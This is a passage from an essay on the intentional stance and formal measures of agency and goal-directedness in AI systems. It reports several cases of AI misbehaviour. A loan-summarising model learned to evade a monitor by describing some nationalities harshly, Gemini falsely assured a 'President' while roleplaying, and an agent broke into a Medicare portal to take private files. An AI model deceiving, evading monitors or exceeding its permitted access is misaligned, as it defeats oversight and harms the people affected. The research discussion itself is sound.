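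Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move while he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But they would not understand what had happened unless they also saw that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett also imagines a human and a Martian competing to predict what follows a telephone call. A woman answers and learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and will buy wine on the way. The human predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by tracking a huge number of physical events, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles away. The human's prediction would still hold if the husband took a detour.

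In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses information theory to make the idea of an objective pattern more precise. He takes a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars, with some random printing errors. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending the rule for the bars and a list of the exceptions can take fewer. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of the 900 dots, so if nine dots are wrong, the list takes about 90 bits and the rule adds a little more. The saving shrinks as the errors increase, and once the dots are completely random, no description is reliably shorter than the dot-by-dot list.

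Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than a dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can come up with that description. Describing behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires compresses it in this way, and allows for exceptions because nobody is perfectly rational. An observer can choose whether to take the stance, but how well it would work is a fact about the system. Dennett calls this position "mild realism" and places it between Jerry Fodor's view that the pattern of belief must be a pattern of structures in the brain and Richard Rorty's view that the pattern exists only in how observers see it.

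This answers the charge of subjectivity, but compression alone doesn't show that a system is best seen as an agent. A record of whether a thermostat's heater was on in each minute of a day takes 1,440 bits. Given the room's temperatures, "it wants the room at about 20 °C" shortens this record considerably, so the agent pattern in the thermostat's behaviour is real by Dennett's definition. But the mechanical rule "on at 19.5 °C, off at 20.5 °C" shortens the record even more, because it gives the exact minute of each switch. Researchers have built formal versions of the intentional stance around such comparisons.

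In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List accepts Dennett's method but interprets its success differently. For Dennett, an intentional system is simply one whose behaviour can be predicted from the intentional stance. List treats this predictability as evidence of agency, and as stronger evidence if we can't adequately explain the system in any other way. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but having the licence isn't what makes them able to. Physicists also take the success of explanations that assume gravity as evidence that gravity exists. List makes intentional agency, understood in this way, one of three conditions for free will.

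On List's reading, the stance can give the wrong answer. A puppet's movements are easy to predict from its character's goals, though the puppet itself has none, as finding the strings would show. An agent could also be so strange that nobody manages to predict it. List doesn't supply a separate test for cases where the evidence from explanation is not enough to decide.

### Beliefs and desires in language agents

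People who work with language models take the intentional stance all the time. They say, for example, that the model thinks the project uses one software tool when it uses another, then add a correction to the prompt and try again. Whether such talk is literally true depends on what beliefs and desires are. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that language agents have both, according to almost all the main theories.

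The central example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that researchers filled with language agents in 2023. Each agent had a written backstory and a file of memories in plain English. A program passed the important memories to a language model, which wrote the agent's plan for the next day. One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans.

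Dispositionalists hold that wanting something is a tendency to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner had such a tendency. Interpretationists such as Dennett ask whether beliefs and desires make sense of the behaviour, and little besides the party connects the planner's many conversations. Representationalists require internal items that have meaning and cause behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the sentences in the memory file qualify, and conclude that the agents have a language of thought, which is English.

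They acknowledge that a language agent might not have beliefs or desires under theories that make conscious experience part of those states, or under psychofunctionalism, which defines mental states by how human cognition works. Their representationalist argument also needs more support, because a sentence labelled as a desire has to affect the agent's actions as a desire would, and the label can't guarantee this.

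Another objection is that a language model may give different answers to the same question when the wording changes, which suggests that the answers don't come from a stable belief. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who reply that training rewards a model only for predicting text, but an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction, so states that work like beliefs could develop as a by-product. Whether such states have developed is largely an empirical question.

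*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why these experiments are difficult. It examines whether anyone can test a detector for strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A test needs examples that are definitely deceptive, and to label those, a researcher has to know what the model believes and wants. Following Dennett, Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two helps to predict the third. With animals, we can usually assume a desire for food, safety or a mate, and so work out beliefs from actions. With a language model, we know neither the beliefs nor the desires, so a single action is compatible with many combinations of the two.

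In one test scenario, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who is guarding classified documents and would prefer to hide an incident. The President then asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that it was, but also described itself snapping to attention with its "posture ramrod straight". It may have been trying to deceive the President, or it may have read the prompt as a request for fiction and tried to write a good scene. Smith and colleagues found that telling the model to stop roleplaying almost always made it drop characters of this kind. But when a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to get it to admit otherwise. They suggest that this prompt had changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its false answers were honest.

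Another of their cases could be either a decision or a triggered response. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, with rewards that favoured applicants of certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or it might just have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but they say only further investigation could tell.

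One recommended test is to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with it. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to fool its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly not fooled, the second explanation looks better. This test works less well on a language model, because a new prompt may change the model's beliefs or start a new roleplay instead of revealing what was there before. Agents that use tools offer better evidence than chatbots, since their actions can contradict their words.

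The Medicare break-in shows why the missing beliefs matter. An agent that wanted to finish its research and believed the files were open to it would have taken them. An agent that believed they were off limits but cared more about the research would have taken them too. Clearly marking the private files might have stopped the first agent, but not the second.

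## Comparing an agent description with a device description

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use a record of what a system observed and did to calculate the probability that it is an agent rather than a device. A device description, such as a thermostat's switching rule, maps inputs directly to outputs without mentioning a goal. An agent description states a goal, such as the thermostat's, and assumes that the system picks outputs that serve it. Orseau and colleagues accept that anyone can describe any physical system in both ways, so the probability expresses how much sense each description makes to a particular observer.

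### How the calculation works

The test case is a gridworld, a simulated floor divided into squares, some of which are walls. A yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right, while four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) stay still. The experimenter chooses the triangle's moves, and the calculation is used to compare the agent and device descriptions of the triangle based on those moves.

A device in this world reacts to its own last move and to the kind of square ahead of it, which can be a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons. That makes 4 × 6 = 24 situations. A rule that fixes one of four moves for each situation can take 4<sup>24</sup> forms, more than 10<sup>14</sup>. Orseau and colleagues average the predictions of all these rules, including noisy versions, and give more weight to rules that have predicted well so far. The mixture learns quickly. When the triangle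 enters a situation for the first time, the mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has made the same move on all n earlier visits, the probability of that move rises to (n + 1)/(n + 4), or 7/10 after six visits.

An agent in this world wants to reach one of the balloons. For each balloon, a program computes the best moves from every square. Since even a rational agent makes mistakes, the agent is modeled as taking one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The agent mixture gives each of the four goals a weight of 1/4 and averages over all error rates from 0 to 1.

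Each mixture then assigns a probability to the complete series of moves. Orseau and colleagues treat "agent" and "device" as equally likely at the start. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then reduces to

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

The probability of any long series of moves is tiny, so the results are easier to read as negative log likelihoods, meaning minus the natural logarithm of the probability. A lower score is better, and a difference of d between two scores corresponds to odds of e<sup>d</sup> to 1. Guessing at random adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the score for each move.

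| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circled for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 250 million to 1 for "device" |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for "agent" |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Nearly 100,000 to 1 for "agent" |
| Changed goals on the way (agents may switch) | 64.49 | 30.30 | About 700 trillion to 1 for "agent" |
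| Same moves (agents may not switch) | 64.49 | 92.14 | About 1 trillion to 1 for "device" |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for "device" |

The circling triangle repeats the same few situations and moves, so after a couple of laps the device mixture predicts it well. The agent mixture does slightly worse than random guessing (which would have scored about 34.7) because circling doesn't lead to any balloon. On the direct route to the magenta balloon, the device mixture has to learn what the triangle does in each new situation, while the goal predicts the whole route from the start. A detour doesn't necessarily change the result. The blue balloon is so hard to reach that arriving there at all is good evidence of a goal, even by a route almost twice as long as necessary.

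In the goal-switching run, the triangle sets off towards one balloon, turns round before reaching it and heads for the green one. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, many of these moves look like mistakes, and the comparison strongly favours the device description. Orseau and colleagues then allow agents to change goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, and the comparison favours the agent description by an even larger factor. The triangle's moves are the same in both cases, and the result changes because the observer is considering a different set of agents.

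The list of goals has a similar effect. In another run, the triangle turns whenever it meets a wall. The only goals in the mixture are balloons, so it doesn't include the natural description that the triangle wants to avoid walls.

The random run shows that the result only compares the two descriptions with each other. Guessing would have scored about 138.6 over 100 moves, better than either mixture, but the calculation still gives "device" a probability of 0.92 because it has no option for "neither".

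### The thermostat and the Go network

Orseau and colleagues didn't run the calculation on any real machine, but they discuss what it should show for two familiar ones. They consider the thermostat a borderline case because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. A minute-by-minute record of the heater might favour the device description, because the switching rule fits that record better.

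Their other example is AlphaGo's policy network, playing without search. They regard it as entirely reactive but still think it strongly invites an agent description. A mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes only a few words.

But an observer can't predict a move from those few words without working out which moves help to win. In the gridworld, a program can calculate the best route to a balloon almost at once, but nobody can calculate perfect play in Go. The verdict on the network therefore depends on how the observer counts this computation.

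Orseau and colleagues discuss this problem when they extend the method beyond gridworlds. One option is to give each description a starting weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is its length in bits, and to ignore how long it takes to run. A single program could then take any goal and compute the actions that serve it best. Attaching this program to a goal turns an agent description into a device description that is longer by a fixed amount, so the agent description's advantage can never exceed that amount. The observer can instead penalise slow programs. But if the penalty applies to the time devices spend planning and not to the time agents do, nearly everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating, for example by counting the length of each goal twice. They present this as one possible correction, and a different one could change the result in a close case.

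### Behaviour that is optimal by accident

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that the method can't handle very simple choices. If a system makes a single choice between two options, the description of what it did is already as short as it can be, so adding a goal can't shorten it. The gridworld formulas support this objection. With two moves, one situation and one goal, both mixtures assign a probability of 1/(T + 1) to T moves in a row that serve the goal, so the odds stay even however often the system repeats its choice.

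Kenton and colleagues also point out that the method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, so the method might classify it as an agent. A defender could reply that "it stays put" predicts the rock's behavior just as well and is at least as short, so the method wouldn't confidently call the rock an agent. But this reply doesn't use the most obvious fact about the rock, that it would also stay put in a wider pipe. Kenton and colleagues base their own causal definition of agents on this kind of fact.

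The problem with the rock is general, because every system can be described as having beliefs and a goal, though the description may be trivial. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They imagine a theorist who knows a system's policy, meaning how it would respond to every possible series of inputs. The theorist may attribute to the system any goal and any beliefs about its surroundings, true or false, as long as the policy gives the system the best possible chance of achieving that goal in the world it supposedly believes in. For example, a goal that succeeds whatever the system does is trivial because it makes every policy optimal.

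They also ask when a goal and a set of beliefs single out one policy as the only best one. This is possible for exactly the deterministic systems. To construct the attribution, the theorist imagines a world in which any departure from what the system actually does would permanently destroy its chance of success. A tripwire would "believe" that everything is lost if it ever fires on a slack wire or fails to fire on a taut one. A policy that includes randomness can't be uniquely best in this way, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would each do equally well. (Limited memory can change this. McGregor and colleagues discuss a forgetful driver whose best policy is to choose at random, much like the vacuum cleaner that flips a coin.)

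They describe this as, in a sense, a "no-go theorem" for the idea that agents behave in a special way that an observer could test for, and they cite Orseau and colleagues as an example of that approach. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), the companion paper with the proofs, adds that Orseau and colleagues assume well-defined classes of agents and non-agents from the outset. The gridworld calculation avoids the theorem by allowing only four goals, and the general version avoids it by giving long descriptions little weight. The tripwire's imaginary world contains a full copy of the tripwire's rule, so it is no shorter than the device description. Both restrictions are reasonable, but the observer chooses them, and the theorem shows how much the results depend on that choice. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework can't yet identify which attributions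 are more natural or useful.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, test an agent description without comparing it with a competing one. They start with a model of the system's internal workings and a specified problem in which some facts are hidden. They then check whether the system's internal states can consistently be interpreted as beliefs about those facts, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs. This test is stricter than matching behaviour alone, but it requires access to the inside of the system.

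Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use random policies as the alternative to an agent description. They compare two ways of producing a policy. The first draws one at random from all possible policies. The second draws a random reward function and then finds a near-optimal policy for it. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the second procedure divided by its probability under the first, so a policy scores highly if it would do well under many different reward functions. In small simulated worlds with ten states and four actions, the most useful feature for distinguishing policies produced in these two ways was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that did so tended to rate as less goal-directed, so the rock would presumably rate low too.

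### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also compares the agent description with chance, but it gives a score on a continuous scale, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The paper defines a system's choice as goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict the choice well by assuming the system is optimising that function.

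The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see which. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The proposed utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

To test this proposal, we need to predict how a mouse behaves if it wants the cheese but sometimes fails to get it. For each possible success rate, MacDermott and colleagues choose the most random (highest-entropy) policy that achieves it, which avoids adding assumptions beyond the goal. In this example, the probability of each move is proportional to e<sup>βU</sup>, where U is the utility the move leads to and β represents how rational the mouse is. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it chooses the better move more reliably.

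The next step is to find the β that best predicts the real mouse's moves. The probability of moving towards the cheese is e<sup>β</sup>/(e<sup>β</sup> + e<sup>−β</sup>), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing would give ln 0.5 = −0.69. The MEG score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

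A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result, since such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and note that a minus sign could mark these cases. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score. A system that can't affect the outcome scores 0.

MEG doesn't compare the agent description with a device description, so a high score isn't evidence against a mechanical explanation. A thermostat that heats a cold room and leaves a warm one alone gets the maximum score if that is the only best policy for the goal we attribute to it, however simple its mechanism. MEG measures how goal-directed behaviour is, which is useful for monitoring AI systems, but it can't by itself separate decisions from triggered responses.

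MEG also works when the goal is unknown. A program searches a large class of utility functions and reports the highest score it finds. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal region without being blown off a cliff. When the region was a single square, an optimal policy scored 37.8 for the true goal. When they extended the region along two edges of the grid, this score fell to between 16.8 and 21.4, because more policies would have succeeded anyway. But the best score over all the utility functions tried stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always headed for the nearest part of the region, so a narrower goal than the real one fit its behavior better.

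The choice of variables matters as much here as the list of balloons did in the gridworld. If the utility function may depend directly on a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because, as with the tripwire, some utility function rewards exactly what the system does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would have little point. They recommend looking at outcomes in the world instead, but the score may be misleadingly low if the system is pursuing an outcome that nobody thought to measure. The calculation also requires running different policies in the system's environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough.

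### Which goal does the mouse have?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Several of their counterexamples are variations on the mouse. One removes the cheese from the grid, another replaces the mouse with a stone that can't move, and a third replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. With the black hole, random wandering is as good as any plan, so we can't tell from the behaviour whether the system wants the outcome.

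MEG gives 0 in all three cases, because every policy earns the same utility. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this settles the black hole case, since a modeller could count the mouse's two moves as leading to different states. But if both states have the same utility, the score is still 0. MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not necessarily as the lack of a goal. On that reading, these examples show what MEG can't detect, not that it gives a wrong answer.

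The objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this particular piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. Adding a condition to a goal produces a different goal, and the behaviour so far may fit both. This happened in CliffWorld, where a policy that was optimal for the whole goal region looked as if its goal was only the nearest squares. More experiments can rule out some candidate goals, but others always remain.

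Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the same grid. If they compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. A mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MEG and the gridworld calculation both treat everything outside the system as a fixed environment, which a language agent doesn't have when it negotiates with people or other agents.

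They conclude that these measures show only how well a formal model fits a system, and propose studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with many agents. Much of this would not surprise the researchers they criticise. The subtitle of *Agents and Devices* is "A Relative Definition of Agency", and MacDermott and colleagues state that MEG depends on the chosen variables. But the score is objective once the model is stated, so anyone who accepts the mouse's options, the possible outcomes and their utilities will get 0.19.

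### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A mouse that misses the cheese may not want it, or it may simply be bad at finding its way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations by measuring ability first. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

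GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

The tests take place in a simulated world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a language model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but the readings have a random error of around 10%, so careful work requires repeated measurements. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. A simulation then uses the model's errors in that test to estimate how high its towers would be if it measured just as well in the tower task.

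Suppose towers built from randomly chosen pairs of blocks average 15 cm, and a model could average 16.8 cm if it made full use of its measuring ability. If its towers average 15.9 cm, its score is (15.9 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its limited ability allows.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Conversation length didn't fully explain such lapses, since the Gemini models generally did better when the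 researchers took them through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation.

Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better when instructed to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. These models are now far behind the best ones, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

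A model with goals may still score low if its developers trained it to keep its answers short or to finish quickly, since either aim would compete with careful measurement. A high score doesn't show that a model makes decisions, because even a thermostat would presumably score 1 by doing everything its few abilities permit. Everitt and colleagues considered using the number of measurements as a simpler sign of motivation, but some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same request, so a high count may not reflect persistence.

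Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found something like a habit in otherwise purposeful behaviour. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move towards a goal square on grids it could see in full. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference to its performance, as one would expect if it was following the goal rather than the look of a particular map. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in its instructions didn't always override this association.

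They also checked whether the model's mistakes made sense given its beliefs about the grid. They used a second, smaller network to decode a rough map from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Some of these matches could be coincidence, because two of the four directions are often equally good. Still, the result suggests that if we test only behaviour, we can mistake a false belief for a missing goal.

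False beliefs also limit prediction. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent uses an internal model of the world, and derive bounds on how well its past behaviour predicts what it will do in a new environment. Two agents with different internal maps might make the same moves in every grid tested, then take different routes when a wall is moved.

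## Changing what an action leads to

An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system or its surroundings, made to see what else changes, such as moving a wall to see whether an agent changes its route. Kenton and colleagues use one kind of intervention to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock blocking the pipe is not an agent on this definition, because it would stay where it is even if blocking the pipe had a different effect.

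### The mouse on the ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can move left or right, but the floor is icy, so with probability 0.25 it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. Unlike the mouse in MacDermott and colleagues' example, this one can't see the cheese before it moves. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0.

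If the mouse goes right, it can get the cheese in two ways. It can keep its footing when the cheese is on the right, or slip when the cheese is on the left. Going right is therefore worth (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7, and going left is worth (0.75 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 0.9) = 0.3. An experimenter can change either probability:

| Chance of slipping | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Value of going right | Value of going left |
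|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A mouse that normally goes right to get cheese goes left if it knows the cheese has moved to the other side. It also goes left if the ice gets so slippery that it usually ends up on the side opposite the one it chose. If both changes happen, it goes right.

A clockwork mouse that always runs to the right would get the cheese 70% of the time in the original set-up, as often as the real mouse, and a record of their moves would look the same. After the experimenter moves the cheese, the clockwork mouse would still run to the right, and its success rate would fall to 30%.

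### Changing one outcome or changing the rule

The experimenter can move the cheese in two ways. One is to wait until the mouse has settled on going right and then put the cheese on the left once. The mouse cannot know this, so it goes right as usual, and its failure is not evidence for or against its being an agent. The other is to change the probability from 0.9 to 0.1 for a long series of trials, so that the mouse can learn from the results.

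Kenton and colleagues build this difference into their causal models. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule that produces its value. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism for the position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism for the reward is the chance that the cheese is on the right. Putting the cheese on the left for one trial changes an outcome but no mechanism. To test for agency, an experimenter has to change a mechanism, give the mouse time to learn, and watch enough trials to see whether its decision rule has changed.

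### Marking decisions and goals on a causal graph

Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that finds the agents in a system. It draws a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second while everything else stays fixed. The steps are as follows:

1. Take each pair of variables, including the mechanisms. Hold all the others fixed, vary one of the pair and see whether the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow.
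2. Take each arrow that runs from the mechanism of some variable W to the mechanism of another variable V. Cut W off from everything it affects and repeat the experiment. If V's mechanism still responds, W matters for its own sake and not only as a means to something else.
3. Restore W's effects, cut V off from everything it affects, and repeat the experiment. If V's mechanism stops responding, it had been responding because of what V brings about.
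4. If an arrow passes both checks, mark V as a decision and W as a goal. Decisions and goals that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

In the mouse example, the first step draws two arrows to the mouse's decision rule, one from the chance of slipping and one from the chance that the cheese is on the right. If the experimenter then hands out cheese by tossing a coin, wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, so its position was only a means of getting cheese. The arrow from the cheese remains in this check because nothing in the graph depends on the cheese. If the experimenter instead carries the mouse to the same square whatever it chooses, the mouse has no reason to adapt to where the cheese is likely to be. The arrow from the cheese therefore passes both checks, and the algorithm marks the choice as a decision and the cheese as its goal.

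The third step excludes changes in behavior that don't depend on what the action leads to. Suppose a more powerful heater warps the metal strip in a thermostat, so that the thermostat switches at a different temperature. The strip would warp even if the heater ran on a timer instead of being controlled by the thermostat, so the algorithm doesn't mark the switching as a decision.

The method can reveal influence that a simpler analysis misses. A system that recommends videos or articles may push users towards extreme views because people with such views click more predictably. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. An earlier analysis had concluded that the system would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly build such models from users'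 past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, those data would change, which would change the predicted clicks and, in turn, the system's policy. On their definition, the system may therefore still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

"Discovering Agents" proves that the algorithm draws the correct graph under strong assumptions. Every agent must respond optimally to every change, and must not switch between equally good rules for no reason. The experimenter must be able to set each mechanism at will, which is realistic for a simulation but not for a company. The proof also excludes separate agents with the same goal. If a household robot has exactly the same goal as its owner, the algorithm treats the two as a single agent. The algorithm's results also depend on which variables the experimenter includes.

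### The thermostat, the frozen network and their makers

Suppose someone replaces the heater with a unit that cools the room. At 19.5 °C the thermostat closes the circuit, the room gets colder, and the circuit stays closed. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent on this definition, even though it corrects errors reliably when a heater is attached.

If the designers had known that the unit would cool the room, however, they would have wired the switch the other way. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. A creation process is the design, training or evolution that gave a system its policy. It resembles Dretske's structuring cause, but Dretske was explaining how the thermostat actually got its wiring, whereas this test depends on how it would have been wired if its actions had a different effect. Likewise, a tripwire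 is not an agent by itself, but it counts as one together with its creation process, because the person who laid it would have used something else if closing the switch had disarmed the charge.

The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts a network's parameters to earn more reward. If the actions had different effects, the training would produce a different policy, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent. The learned policy is not in general an agent, because its parameters no longer change.

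Suppose the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won. A frozen network that receives only the board position would keep playing for territory. If it was trained by rewarding wins, retraining under the new rules would teach it to give territory away. Maddison and colleagues trained their network on records of professional games. The same records would produce the same network whatever the rules were, so this test and Dretske's give the same result about that network's goal.

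A network that plays like a professional does not count as an agent, while a committee of thermostat designers and their thermostat together do, which may seem odd. Kenton and colleagues accept that including the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. Whether the network alone counts as an agent still matters to anyone about to use it under new rules, because the network will not adjust to them.

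### What counts as informing a machine

A system can adapt to a change only if information about the change reaches it. The mouse gets this information from repeated trials, and a person can get it from a sentence. Kenton and colleagues therefore require experimenters to make changes in a way that the system's policy can respond to. This prevents the mouse from failing the test unfairly because someone moved the cheese once in secret. But it makes failures harder to interpret, because a system that doesn't adapt may not be an agent or may not have received the information.

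Passing a single test of this kind is also weak evidence that a machine is doing more than reacting. Some thermostats have a switch marked "heat" and "cool". When an installer moves it to "cool", the thermostat starts turning the unit on in a warm room instead of a cold one. We could say that the installer informed the thermostat and it adapted, or that the installer replaced one rule with another. Either way, the manufacturer had foreseen the change and stored a response to it.

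Language agents are harder to classify because they receive instructions and news about the world in the same form. Suppose an agent must keep a greenhouse at 20 °C using a tool that accepts the commands "warmer" and "cooler". An electrician accidentally swaps two wires, and the developer adds a sentence to the agent's context saying that the tool now works in reverse. When the greenhouse gets cold, an agent that uses this sentence will send the command "cooler". Its behaviour has adapted, although none of the model's parameters have changed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that feedback from the world changes the parameters only if developers use records of such runs for further training.

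Whether its policy has adapted depends on what we count as input. If a policy maps everything the system has observed to an action, as in Levine's notation, the added sentence is one more observation, and the same frozen policy has responded to it. If the policy is the rule that connects temperatures with commands, the sentence has reversed that rule. The mouse example supports the second reading, because we say the mouse's decision rule changes when it learns that the cheese has moved, even though the way its brain learns may stay the same throughout the experiment. On this reading, the language model alone is a frozen policy, but the language agent, which includes the context, can adapt.

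Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) come to a similar conclusion in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*. They build on Kenton and colleagues' definition to describe "functional agency", which comes in degrees. To have it, a system must generate actions that serve an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. In their account, the thermostat does not adapt, language models adapt to their context without changing their parameters, and some robotic grippers adapt by updating their parameters after failed grasps. Humans rank highest because they can reconsider how they learn and give up a whole strategy.

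The greenhouse agent might still be following a stored pattern, since its training data probably included many texts where people swap two commands after reading that something works in reverse. An experimenter could check this by testing the notice and the reversal separately. In one run, the electrician reverses the tool but nobody tells the agent. If the agent monitors the results of its commands, it should see the temperature fall after it sends "warmer" and change its commands. In another run, the developer adds the notice but the tool works normally. An agent that reacts only to the wording will keep cooling a cold greenhouse, while one that checks the results should go back to its old commands.

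A related test can show which effect an agent is acting for. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would find some other action just as good, were that action guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it. Ward and colleagues also use a behavioural version of the definition to infer the intentions of reinforcement learning agents and language models.

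An investigator could apply this test to the Medicare break-in by putting the statistics needed for the research task in the agent's folder and replaying the run. If the agent then did not break into the portal, this would suggest that it had originally broken in to get the statistics. If it still broke in, it was probably after something else or reacting to another part of its context. The result would need careful interpretation because the added text could also change what the agent takes its task to be, as in Smith and colleagues' deception tests.

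### Adapting to many changes

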